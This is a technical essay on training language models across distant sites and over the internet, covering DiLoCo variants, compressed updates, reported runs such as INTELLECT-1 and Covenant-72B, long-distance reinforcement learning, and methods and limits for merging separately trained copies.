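Independent learners also make it easier to use spare accelerators for part of a run. In one test, the number of learners rose from 4 to 16 for half of the total work. With perfect scaling, the run would take 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 times as long as with four learners throughout. Decoupled DiLoCo took 0.62 times as long, and data-parallel training took 0.80 times as long because it had to stop each time the cluster changed size.

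### The cost of adding learners

Between synchronizations, each learner develops its own version of the model, and averaging these versions is less effective than keeping them identical throughout. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured how the loss changes with the number of learners. They kept the total training data the same, so each learner had less data when there were more learners. The learners synchronized every 30 steps. The table shows the change in loss compared with data-parallel training.

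| Weights in the model | 1 learner | 2 learners | 4 learners | 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

A single learner with an outer step does better than data-parallel training because the outer step itself helps. Separation therefore raises the loss somewhat more than it appears to in the table. For the 2.4-billion-weight model, eight learners had a 1.1% higher loss than data-parallel training, but 1.5% higher than one learner with an outer step.

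Charles and colleagues emphasize that the penalty shrinks as models grow, which is clear up to 2.4 billion weights. With four learners, the losses they report are 0.26%, 0.27% and 0.29% above data-parallel training at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion weights, so the penalty does not seem to shrink further. For the two largest models, they used settings predicted from the smaller ones instead of searching for the best settings, which may explain why the trend stopped.

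A difference of 1% in loss matters because loss falls very slowly as computation increases. Charles and colleagues fitted their results with the formula

loss ≈ 19.226 × N<sup>−0.0985</sup> × M<sup>0.0116</sup>

where N is the number of weights and M is the number of learners. If a developer doubles both the model and its training data, the computation increases fourfold but the loss falls by less than 7%. According to the formula, going from one learner to eight raises the loss by 2.4%. To make up for this, the developer would need a model 1.28 times as large and 1.28 times as much data, which takes 1.28<sup>2</sup>, or about 1.6 times, as much computation.

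Epoch AI interprets the same study as showing a 1.5-fold penalty at eight learners. It extrapolates this to a 6-fold penalty at 10,000 learners, while the formula gives about 9-fold. Both extrapolations are highly speculative because Charles and colleagues tested at most eight learners. The formula also assumes the same relative penalty for every model size, but the measured penalty was smaller in larger models. At 2.4 billion weights, the measured losses correspond to a compute penalty of about 1.3-fold for eight learners compared with one.

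A large company could keep the number of learners low. If it ran Steinhardt's million copies in eight datacenters and pooled updates within each site first, it would have only eight learners, and the penalty would be modest. A network of 10,000 home computers would probably need many more learners, because slow connections make it hard to group the computers.

Adding learners also had limited benefit in the earlier DiLoCo experiments. Going from 8 learners to 64 lowered the perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, although each new learner brought its own data and total computation rose eightfold. With Decoupled DiLoCo, a 2-billion-weight model did about as well on text with 16 learners as with 8, but its image score fell from 37.6% to 33.6%. The team suggests that a larger model or longer training could reduce this drop.

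Synchronizing rarely also has a benefit even when links are fast. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo works well with larger batches than data-parallel training does. A developer with enough accelerators can process these larger batches in parallel and finish in fewer steps.

They also simulated how much bandwidth much larger models would need without fragments or 4-bit messages. To keep learners computing 95% of the time, Llama 3 with 405 billion weights needed 324 Gb/s with data-parallel training, 34 Gb/s when synchronizing every 100 steps, and 13 Gb/s when synchronizing every 300 steps. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 687, 72 and 28 Gb/s. A single 800 Gb/s wavelength could carry any of these. The simulation assumed steps of 20 to 26 seconds. A site with more accelerators would finish steps sooner and need proportionally more bandwidth.

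### Why outer gradients shrink when averaged

An outer gradient can be pictured as an arrow from the weights a learner has reached back to the weights it started from. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper found that different learners' arrows are nearly orthogonal (at right angles). A space with billions of dimensions has room for billions of directions at right angles to each other, and two random directions in it are almost always close to perpendicular.

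Perpendicular arrows partly average out. Suppose there are M of them, each of length R. By Pythagoras' theorem, their sum has length √M × R. Dividing by M gives the length of the average:

√M × R / M = R / √M

The average is 0.71 times the original length for 2 learners, 0.35 times for 8, and 0.25 times for 16. If all the learners had moved in exactly the same direction, the average would have kept its full length.

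The shrinking is partly desirable. Part of each learner's arrow reflects what all the data have in common, and part reflects the particular examples that learner saw. Suppose the common part has length 0.2R and makes up 4% of the squared length of each arrow. When eight learners average their arrows, the common part stays the same and the individual parts mostly cancel. The average is 0.4R long, and the common part now makes up 25% of its squared length. The average is shorter but points in a more reliable direction, so the outer step can be longer. Consistent with this, Charles and colleagues found that the best outer learning rate increases with the number of learners.

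A developer would therefore have to adjust the outer step whenever the number of learners changed. Decoupled DiLoCo avoids this by having the synchronizer average the arrows' lengths and directions separately, then combine the two averages into one arrow. If every arrow has length R, the result also has length R, however many learners there are.

This made little difference to text scores with eight learners. With 16, it raised the text average from 52.7% to 54.5% and the image average from 28.2% to 33.6%. The team uses ordinary averaging for the table that turns tokens into numbers, because the learners' changes to it were often not close to perpendicular.

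### Sending fewer bits or fewer weights

Four bits per number seems to be close to the limit for simple rounding. Decoupled DiLoCo tested smaller messages on a 2-billion-weight model with simulated failures. Compared with 16 bits, the loss rose by 0.09% with 4 bits, 32% with 2 bits and 83% with 1 bit. The average score on image benchmarks fell from 36.6% to 34.4% with 4 bits, mostly because of a single benchmark, and to zero with 1 bit.

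Other methods correct the rounding errors later. In error feedback, a learner stores the difference between the full change and the rounded version it sent, then adds this difference to its next message. Small changes therefore build up until they are large enough to send. Thérien and colleagues combined error feedback with a different optimizer, Muon, in a method called MuLoCo. In 2025 they reported that rounding to 2 bits with this method caused almost no loss of quality. The poor result at 2 bits is therefore a limit of simple rounding rather than of DiLoCo in general.

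Sparse methods send changes for only some of the weights. In SparseLoCo, a 2025 method by Sarfi and colleagues, each learner sends the largest 1–3% of its changes and keeps the rest for later through error feedback. The learner must also specify which weights it has chosen. If it picks 1 weight in 100, identifying each one takes about 8 bits and SparseLoCo uses 2 more for the change itself. At about 10 bits per chosen weight, the message is about 160 times smaller than one that sends changes for all the weights at 16 bits each. Epoch AI reports that Covenant AI is using the method to train a model with 72 billion weights over the internet.

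Another approach, called gossip, avoids the all-reduce. In NoLoCo, which Kolehmainen and colleagues proposed in 2025, each learner partly averages its weights with those of one randomly chosen partner. No learner has to wait for the whole group, and information still spreads quickly. If every learner exchanges with one partner per round, a change can reach at most 2 learners after the first round, 4 after the second and 1,024 after the tenth. The learners never all have exactly the same weights, so their weights must stay similar enough for averaging to work.

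## Training runs over real long-distance links

Several groups have trained models over real long-distance links, and their runs show how far the simulations and controlled experiments can be trusted. The table compares five of these runs. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes Google's run. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) reports training on public supercomputers in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States. INTELLECT-1 (2024) is a model from the company Prime Intellect. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe Covenant AI's model in *Covenant-72B*. They tested it, INTELLECT-1 and several models trained in ordinary datacenters on the same seven benchmarks, and the table gives the averages.

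| Run | Weights | Tokens | Places | Link speed | Time spent communicating | Quality against a centralized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 12 billion | no figure | 8 learners in 4 US regions | 2–5 Gb/s | hidden behind computing | no figure |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 machines at once | about 0.3 Gb/s (estimate) | 16–18% | 57.7%, against 61.3% for LLaMA-2-7B |
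| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | up to 20 participants at once | 0.5 Gb/s down, 0.11 Gb/s up (as reported) | 5.5% | 69.6%, against 69.3% for K2 and 71.3% for LLaMA-2-70B |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | over 500 billion | 330 machines over 40 days | hundreds of Mb/s | no figure | loss "within a small margin" |
| Three supercomputers | 0.6 billion | about 4 billion | up to 7,400 km apart | about 0.2 Gb/s (estimate) | 32% | perplexity 34.7, against 28.2 |

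Almost all of these figures come from the developers themselves. The main exception is INTELLECT-1's test scores, which a competitor measured.

### Google's run across four regions

Google placed one learner in the Midwest, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and three in the West. They trained about as fast as eight learners in a single datacenter. Douillard points out that datacenters can often get 2–5 Gb/s from their existing internet connections.

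He also says that the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. The technical report, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, puts the difference at 10 to 20 times or more and calls this a "somewhat contrived comparison", because a company would reserve extra bandwidth for a large run and the team did not. The speedup depends heavily on the link's bandwidth. With data-parallel training at 16 bits per weight, four regions in a ring would each send 288 Gb per step, which takes 58 seconds at 5 Gb/s. If computing a step took 3 seconds, the whole step would take about 20 times as long as the computing alone. At 100 Gb/s, it would take about twice as long.

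The team published the speed of this run but no benchmark scores. Its quality comparisons cover other models, with at most 9 billion weights.

### Runs over the ordinary internet

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo on up to 14 machines, each with eight H100 accelerators. The machines computed for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and then exchanged their weight changes at 8 bits per weight. The exchange took 7 minutes according to Epoch AI, or 8.3 minutes according to Lidin and colleagues. In a ring of 14, each machine would send 149 Gb, so the effective speed was about 0.3 Gb/s.

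INTELLECT-1 scored lower than LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller model that Meta released in 2023. On MMLU, a knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and LLaMA-2-7B scored 41.7%. Training over long distances may not be the reason, since Meta used twice as many tokens and about 40% more computation. Epoch AI combined the developers' test results into a single capability score and found that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period that took a similar amount of computation.

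A larger model does not always perform better. Nous Research trained Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model, over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens. It averaged only 49.0% on the same seven benchmarks, and its MMLU score of 24.2% was no better than guessing. Nous used a different method, DeMo, which communicates at every step but sends only part of each update.

Covenant-72B is the largest finished model in the table. Anyone with at least eight B200 accelerators could take part. At least 70 participants did, and an average of 17 contributed to each round. Because some might send useless or dishonest updates, a program called a validator tested whether an update reduced the model's loss on small samples of text. It also checked that the update helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text, which made it harder to copy someone else's work. A blockchain system rewarded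 the participants.

The participants used SparseLoCo and synchronized every 30 steps. Each sent 1 in 64 of its changes, using 2 bits for the change and 12 for its position:

72,000,000,000 / 64 × (2 + 12) = 15.75 billion bits

Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, over connections limited to 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads. Sending every change at 32 bits would have required 146 times as much data.

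These numbers are inconsistent. Uploading 15.75 Gb at 110 Mb/s takes 143 seconds, and downloading updates from the 19 other participants at 500 Mb/s takes another 10 minutes. At those speeds, communication would take 38% of the time instead of 5.5%. The reported 70 seconds would be more plausible if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight accelerators, which would let each participant download at 4 Gb/s. In either case, the links were far slower than those inside a datacenter.

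Covenant-72B scored about as well as K2, a 65-billion-weight model trained on a conventional cluster with about 15% more computation. LLaMA-2-70B scored higher on average but was trained on nearly twice as many tokens as Covenant-72B. Neither comparison isolates the effect of distance, because the models learned from different data. Covenant AI used DCLM, a collection of web text from 2024, and finished with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material. Jeffrey Li and colleagues, who introduced DCLM, reported that a conventionally trained model with 7 billion weights scored 64% on MMLU, close to Covenant-72B's 67%, although the two tests used somewhat different formats. The smaller model took less than a quarter of the computation. The Covenant-72B run shows that participants can train a useful large model over the internet, but a centralized run with the same data might have produced a better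 one.

The team extended the run's training schedule when fewer participants joined than expected. Late in training, the loss stopped falling, so the team reduced the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped.

Pluralis-8B gives better evidence about unreliable machines. According to *Agora*, the run maintained about 170,000 tokens per second while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of computing power, it processed 63% as many tokens as a datacenter with H100s. In separate tests on models with a billion weights, quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, and it recovered once the system removed the failing machines. Pluralis also found only a small difference in loss between the main run and a centralized reference run.

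The supercomputer experiment had a less favourable result. Palanciyan and colleagues used the same number of steps, number of tokens and combined batch size as in a centralized run, but the perplexities in the table correspond to a loss about 6% higher. Charles and colleagues found penalties below 1% for two to four learners with a model of 335 million weights, though they synchronized every 30 steps instead of every 100 and tuned their settings carefully. The supercomputer run may also have been too short to recover from early differences between the learners. Frontier in Tennessee and LUMI in Finland dropped out and Snellius in the Netherlands finished alone, so the run was not a full test of three sites.

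In this experiment, training even a small model on two of the supercomputers took 19 hours 48 minutes, compared with 5 hours 41 minutes on Snellius alone. When both sites had equal work per step, the faster one was idle for 75% of each round. Giving it more work reduced this to 8%. Exchanging and saving the weights took about 110 seconds per round, although a 5 Gb/s link could carry the 11 Gb message in just over 2 seconds. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 100 would cut this overhead from 32% to 5.7% of the time, but Palanciyan and colleagues did not measure how it would affect quality.

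### Frontier models in several datacenters

The largest AI companies have disclosed very little about their multi-site training. In its 2023 report on the first Gemini models, Google said it had trained Gemini Ultra across several datacenters and that its network was fast enough for ordinary synchronous training. The 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 again describes data-parallel training across several datacenters. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 in more than one datacenter at the same time. None of these disclosures includes the distance between the sites, the speed of the links or the share of time spent communicating.

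Google's reports show that a company can train a frontier model at several sites while still synchronizing them at every step. This would be easiest between nearby sites with many fibre pairs, such as Google's group in Iowa and Nebraska. In April 2026 Douillard still described tightly synchronized training as highly effective for the best current models, and presented Decoupled DiLoCo as one of several approaches Google was exploring for the future.

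### Reinforcement learning over distance

Companies use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning after it has learned from text. This kind of training is easier to spread over long distances because most of the work is running the model. Machines called rollout workers generate attempts at problems, and a trainer uses the scored attempts to adjust the weights. With GRPO, a common method, the trainer compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely.

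Only the trainer calculates gradients, so gradients do not have to cross the long links. The workers send back text, and 4,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each come to about 0.7 Gb. The trainer has to send every worker the new weights, which are much larger. A model with 32 billion weights at 16 bits each comes to 512 Gb, which takes 17 minutes to send at 0.5 Gb/s.

The workers can keep using the old weights during this transfer, and their attempts remain useful because each update changes the model only slightly. Suppose the transfer takes 17 minutes, an attempt takes 8 minutes, and the trainer finishes an update every 10 minutes. An attempt will then be two or three updates old when it reaches the trainer. Epoch AI says that such systems often allow a lag of 2 to 5 updates.

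The error from old attempts grows with the lag and with the size of each update. *ECHO-2* (2026) cites a mathematical result for GRPO in which the error in the gradient is of the order of

S × η

where S is the lag in steps and η is the learning rate. A trainer that changes the weights more cautiously can therefore tolerate a longer lag.

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train a 32-billion-weight model with rollout workers around the world. Training can run two steps ahead of the workers. The trainer splits new weights into pieces and sends them to relay servers, and the workers start downloading before the relays have the whole set. The relays keep only the five latest versions of the weights, and the system usually rejects attempts made with outdated ones.

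Strangers ran many of the workers, so Jaghouar and colleagues also needed to check that each one had used the right model. Each worker sends a compact fingerprint of its hidden states along with its text. A validator runs the text through the model with the correct weights and compares the result with the fingerprint. This check is up to 100 times faster than generating the text.

More than 800 machines took part, according to Epoch AI, and the workers used about four times as much computing power as the trainer. The ratio was high partly because the trainer discarded groups of attempts that all received the same score, since it could learn nothing from them. Roughly 80% of the computing could therefore be done far away, while the trainer stayed in one place. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the final model was better than QwQ-32B, the model they started from. This shows that the model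 learned, but this comparison can't show whether using old attempts made it learn less.

Distributing weights is far quicker inside a datacenter than over the internet. *Laminar* (2025) reports sending a 72-billion-weight model to 127 other machines in under 1.6 seconds. At 16 bits per weight, sending the same model to one worker over a 0.5 Gb/s link would take 38 minutes. Generating the attempts takes hundreds to thousands of seconds, so distribution time is negligible in the datacenter but may exceed generation time over the internet.

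ECHO-2 keeps the trainer in one stable cluster and limits how old the workers' weights may be. Its workers help distribute new weights to each other, so the trainer does not have to send a copy to each one. But *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) points out that each worker still receives the whole model. It also notes that some methods need attempts from an almost current model. One example is distillation in which a student model learns from a teacher's assessment of the student's own output.

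The messages could be much smaller. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), more than 98.5% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same from one step to the next, even when the workers received new weights only every 32 steps. Reinforcement learning usually changes weights very slightly, and most of the changes disappear when the system rounds the weights to 16 bits. If 1.5% of 32 billion weights change and each needs 16 bits for its value and 8 for its position, the message is 11.5 Gb instead of 512 Gb and takes 23 seconds to send at 0.5 Gb/s.

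These systems resemble Steinhardt's forecast of copies that send their experience to a central server, except that each copy sends text instead of a weight update, and the trainer does the learning. Sending text avoids most of the traffic to the server, but the trainer needs enough computing power to process it all. Prime Intellect did not find long-distance training attractive enough to use in every run, and it trained INTELLECT-3, a larger successor, in a centralized setting.

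### How far internet training could grow

In December 2025 Epoch AI examined whether volunteers and small companies could train a frontier model over the internet. It concluded that bandwidth was unlikely to stop much larger runs, but that finding enough computing power would be difficult.

Epoch AI's argument about bandwidth starts from INTELLECT-1, which used only two ways to save traffic. Sending 4 bits per change instead of 8, and only a quarter of the changes, would allow a model 8 times as large. Developers usually increase the training data in proportion to the model, so the run would use 64 times as much computation. Overlapping communication with computing could double the model again, for another factor of 4. INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations, so the combined result is

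6 × 10<sup>22</sup> × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>

This is roughly the scale of GPT-4, but well below the largest models of 2025. Covenant-72B has since partly supported the argument. Its participants sent about 0.2 bits per weight in each exchange, compared with 8 for INTELLECT-1, and trained a model seven times as large. No run has yet tested these savings near frontier scale.

The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI estimated that the biggest training runs over the internet had used 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about 1,000 times less than xAI's Grok 4. By the usual estimate of 6 operations per weight per token, Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which is within that range. The network that trained it, the largest active one Epoch AI found, was about 300 times less powerful than Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta.

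Internet training had been growing about 20-fold per year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. At those rates the gap shrinks by a factor of 4 each year, so a 1,000-fold gap would take five years to close. Epoch AI says five and a half, and doubts that the growth can continue for that long. It looked at two earlier projects to judge how much computing power people might contribute:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second at its peak. In 100 days, such a network could perform about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.
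- The Bitcoin network has equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI datacenters, enough for a run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

From these cases, Epoch AI estimates that internet networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. Even the largest datacenter held less than 2% of the world's AI hardware, so there is plenty outside the biggest sites. But its owners would have to contribute it, and companies that can afford their own datacenters have little reason to use a less efficient method. Epoch AI therefore does not expect internet training to catch up with the frontier this decade, but says it could still weaken regulations that depend on monitoring large datacenters.

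### The penalty at 10,000 learners

Epoch AI's estimate of a sixfold penalty at 10,000 learners implicitly assumes that every eightfold increase in learners costs another factor of 1.5. Since 10,000 is about 8<sup>4.43</sup>, the penalty is

1.5<sup>4.43</sup> ≈ 6

The result is sensitive to small changes in the starting figure. It would be only about 3-fold with the 1.3-fold penalty measured at 2.4 billion weights, compared with 9-fold from the formula of Charles and colleagues.

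Batch size is another reason to doubt the extrapolation. If 10,000 learners split a batch of 63 million tokens, the size in Epoch AI's DeepSeek-V3 example, each would process only 6,300 tokens per step, and its gradient would be very noisy. If each learner instead kept a normal batch, the combined batch would be so large that most of the extra examples would add little.

Such large batches may explain why going from 8 to 64 learners barely improved the model in the original DiLoCo experiments. Under Epoch AI's rule, the increase should have helped about as much as using five times as much computation. That model had only 150 million weights, and larger models can make use of larger batches, so a frontier run may gain more from extra learners than this result suggests.

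Covenant AI's way of exchanging updates would also have to change, because each participant downloads the updates of all the others. With 10,000 participants, a single round would take more than three and a half days at 0.5 Gb/s. Servers could instead add the updates together and send each participant only the total.

A network of 10,000 computers could have fewer than 10,000 learners, because a learner can span several machines. Pluralis splits each copy of its model across at least seven, and groups of seven would make about 1,400 learners. Epoch AI's rule then gives a penalty of about 4-fold. Epoch AI's main conclusion does not depend on the exact figure, because any penalty between 3-fold and 9-fold is small beside the 1,000-fold gap in computing power. The penalty would be a much bigger obstacle if larger models behaved like the small one in the DiLoCo experiments, because adding more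 learners would then hardly help.

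## Merging copies that have learned different things

The training runs over long-distance links favoured averaging because the learners started from the same weights, saw similar text and usually synchronized within an hour. Deployed copies would spend days on different tasks, such as drafting contracts or debugging software, and their weights would drift apart if they kept learning. A fast link would help them pool this experience only if the merged model kept what each copy had learned.

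### Ways to combine what copies know

The simplest method is to average the weights of all M copies:

θ = (θ<sub>1</sub> + … + θ<sub>M</sub>) / M

To check whether averaging two copies' weights will produce a good model, researchers move in a straight line from one copy's weights to the other's and measure the loss along the way. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average of the losses at its two ends. Copies that started from the same trained model usually have a low barrier, while networks that started from different random weights usually have a high one, because units with similar roles end up in different positions and averaging mixes unrelated units.

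A second method works with the changes instead of the weights. A task vector is the difference between a copy's weights and the original weights θ<sub>0</sub>:

τ<sub>m</sub> = θ<sub>m</sub> − θ<sub>0</sub>

Task arithmetic adds the vectors, multiplied by a number λ that the developer chooses:

θ = θ<sub>0</sub> + λ × (τ<sub>1</sub> + … + τ<sub>M</sub>)

If λ = 1/M, the result is the plain average. A task vector is an outer gradient with the sign reversed, so a DiLoCo round without momentum performs the same operation.

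Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, one copy raises it to 1.30 and another leaves it alone. Averaging gives 1.15, which loses half of the first copy's change. Adding the vectors with λ = 1 gives 1.30. But if the second copy instead lowers the weight to 0.80, adding gives 1.10, which matches neither copy's value, a problem researchers call interference.

Two popular methods try to reduce interference. TIES discards each copy's smallest changes, determines whether the remaining changes to each weight raise or lower it on balance, and averages only the changes in that direction. In the example, the result would be 1.30, and the second copy's change would be dropped. DARE discards some of the changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it keeps 20% of them, it multiplies those by 5.

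Copies that trained adapters can combine those instead. An adapter changes a matrix of weights by s × B × A, where A and B are its two thin matrices and s is a fixed scale. The average change is

(s / M) × (B<sub>1</sub> × A<sub>1</sub> + … + B<sub>M</sub> × A<sub>M</sub>)

In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) advise against averaging the A's and the B's separately. For example, if A and B are single numbers, one copy might have A = 1 and B = 1, and another A = −1 and B = −1. Both have learned the same change, because 1 × 1 = (−1) × (−1) = 1. But the average of the A's and the average of the B's are both 0, so the merged adapter would do nothing.

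The exact sum of many adapters is also larger than any one of them. For Llama-3-70B, about 340 adapters of rank 16 take up as much space as the full weights. A site with more copies than that could add up their changes and send one full-sized update.

In distillation, one copy trains on another's outputs. For each token, the student tries to reduce

loss = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, p is the teacher's probability for that token and q is the student's. Sending all the teacher's probabilities would take about 256 kilobytes per token, 120,000 times as much as the token itself. A developer can instead send only the text, which amounts to setting p to 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for the others.

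Distillation can work between models with different weights and even different structures. Rohan Anil, Hinton and colleagues found in 2018 that two networks training on separate data could share knowledge by learning to match each other's predictions. This worked even when the predictions came from an outdated version of the other network, and the method let them fit very large datasets about twice as fast.

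The table compares the messages one copy of Llama-3-70B would send over a 5 Gb/s link. The last row is for copies that write down what they have learned without changing their weights.

| Method | Message | Size | Time | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging or task vectors | a 16-bit change for every weight | 140 GB | 3.7 minutes | changes that shrink or clash |
| Combining adapters | an adapter of rank 16 | 0.41 GB | 0.7 s | the same, and whatever does not fit in the adapter |
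| Distillation | 100 million tokens of text | 0.21 GB | 0.4 s | skills the text does not exercise |
| Written notes | one page | 1.4 kB | 35 ms | whatever the writer leaves out |

Even the largest of these messages would take less than 0.3% of a day to send, so a site that first combined its own copies' changes could easily exchange the result with another site daily. Distillation sends little data but needs much more computation. Training a 70-billion-weight student on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or roughly 30 H100-hours. With daily exchanges, the network is a small obstacle, and the success of pooling depends mostly on how well the merging works.

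### Learners with different data

In one of the original DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues trained learners on different kinds of text. They sorted web documents into groups by similarity, gave each learner its own group, and compared this with dividing the documents at random. The table shows the final perplexity, where lower is better.

| Learners | Different kinds of text | Random division |
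|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.18 | 15.23 |
| 8 | 15.02 | 15.08 |
| 16 | 14.91 | 15.02 |
| 64 | 14.96 | 14.95 |

The learners with random data improved faster at first, but the difference had almost disappeared by the end. This is good evidence that learners can average their changes even if they trained on different text.

Each learner also read 262 million tokens before it synchronized, with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step and 500 steps per round. An instance writing 100 tokens per second would take 30 days to produce that many, so copies that synchronized daily would exchange updates after much less text than these learners did.

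The copies' work could still differ far more than the learners' text did. All the documents came from one collection of web pages, and every learner was trained to predict the next token. The learners also merged 128 times, so damage from one merge could be repaired in the next round. Copies that merge only once, after a long separation, would have no next round.

This difference may explain a result from Google's later work. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that TIES did worse in its setting than both plain averaging and radial-directional averaging, the team's name for averaging lengths and directions separately. Iso-C, which makes the main directions of the combined change equally strong, also did worse than both, as did methods designed for sparse changes. The team tentatively suggests that researchers developed most of these methods for models that had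 trained separately for many steps on different kinds of data, while its own learners merge part of the model at almost every step. It gives no scores for the methods that did worse.

### Longer separation

Horoi and colleagues tested how the length of separate training affects a merge. They fine-tuned copies of T5-Base, a language model with 220 million weights, on seven different tasks and then merged the copies. Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the copies' average accuracy on their own tasks rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, but the merged model's accuracy fell by 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points with every merging method except plain averaging.

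Plain averaging did not get worse with longer training, but its best result was only 65.2%, almost 17 points below the fully trained specialists. Longer training also hurt the other methods on images, where merges with task arithmetic, TIES and DARE lost about 3 points while eight specialists improved from 88.4% to 90.0%. In T5 models with up to 3 billion weights, task arithmetic also peaked early and then declined.

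Horoi and colleagues trace the problem to a small number of difficult examples. Late in training, a specialist is mostly memorizing these examples, and merging destroys most of what it memorized, while what it learned from easier examples survives. If the same is true of copies at work, pooling would preserve common lessons better than unusual ones. The unusual ones may be the most valuable, because other copies are less likely to have learned them already.

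More recently, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) partly disagreed in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* They trained adapters for Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 to 4 billion weights. The five specialists covered mathematics, code, following instructions, multilingual text and safety. For each specialist, they found the training time that gave the best results on held-out data, then saved versions trained for 0.25 to 5 times that long.

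With plain averaging, the longest training lowered the merged model's accuracy by 14 to 23 points, and by up to 45 in single subjects such as mathematics. With TIES, training specialists past the point where each performed best on its own improved the merged model by 2.5 to 8.7 points. The loss barriers between specialists grew with training but stayed moderate. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that longer training gives each specialist more useful knowledge and more noise, and that TIES removes enough noise for the merged model to benefit.

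The two studies therefore disagree about which methods tolerate long separation. For fully fine-tuned models, Horoi and colleagues found plain averaging the most stable and TIES among the least. Kozodoi and colleagues found the reverse for adapters, and suggest that their larger models and higher adapter rank probably explain the difference. Their workshop paper covers only one family of models, with 10,000 training examples per subject. It therefore shows that long separation does not always ruin a merge, but not that TIES would work for copies in general.

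Merging can also weaken behaviour that only one specialist learned. Kozodoi and colleagues measured how often the merged model refused harmful requests. For the largest model, the refusal rate never exceeded 25.5% with plain averaging and fell to 6% after the longest training. With TIES it reached 68.5%. In the 2-billion-weight model, though, the refusal rate with TIES fell from 36% when the specialists were trained to their best point to 16.5% when they were trained three times as much. A company that merged its copies would have to check that the merged model still followed its safety training.

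### More copies

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, examined how the benefit of merging changes with the number of specialists. They made 10,866 merged models, each with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, from specialists in nine areas of mathematics, science and code. The specialists had learned by distillation, from solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1.

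The average loss followed the formula

loss = L + A / (k + b)

where k is the number of merged specialists and b is a small constant. L is the loss that remains however many specialists join. It falls as models grow, while A stays about the same or falls slightly. The loss falls in this way because averaging cancels the individual parts of the specialists' changes, as it does with outer gradients. Their variance, and the extra loss they cause, shrink in proportion to 1/k.

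Five specialists gave 85% of the improvement that all nine gave, and six gave 90%. Setting b = 1 roughly reproduces these percentages, and nine specialists would then provide 80% of the improvement possible with infinitely many of the same kind. The choice of merging method mattered less with more specialists. At 32 billion weights, the four tested methods were within about 2% of each other with eight specialists.

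*Why Do More Experts Fail?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found an even earlier plateau with two methods that search for good combinations of adapters. With one method, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 10.1% with two adapters to 16.2% with four, then fell to 15.0% with ten. That drop is no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the results are stronger evidence of a plateau than of a decline.

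They also offer a proof that merging has a limit. If all changes have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of an average of n changes is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

which approaches σ² × ρ as n grows. This proves that the variance levels off, but the step from variance to what the model can do rests on experiments.

Merging can improve a specialized copy's performance on its own subject if the other copies have learned something related. In a test with physics titles, an adapter for LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 54.9 alone, 56.3 after merging with chemistry and biology adapters, and 57.1 after adding finance and medicine.

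None of these experiments merged more than a few dozen specialists, while the forecasts involve a million copies. Merging may fail at that scale. If only one copy learns something, averaging keeps a millionth of its change to the weights. Adding the changes at full strength would preserve it, but a million perpendicular changes of equal length add up to a change 1,000 times as long as each of them. That would put the merged weights far outside the region where any of the copies had worked. Methods such as TIES could help if each lesson affected only a few weights and different lessons affected different ones, but nobody has shown that this holds for a million lessons.

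### Keeping specialists separate

Developers can avoid much of this interference by not merging everything into one set of weights. In Branch-Train-Merge, which Margaret Li and colleagues proposed in 2022, a developer copies a model, trains each copy on one kind of text, such as legal or scientific writing, and adds the trained copies to a collection. For each new text, the system estimates which copies suit it and combines their predictions. Douillard and colleagues note that the method requires very little communication, because each copy finishes training before anything is combined.

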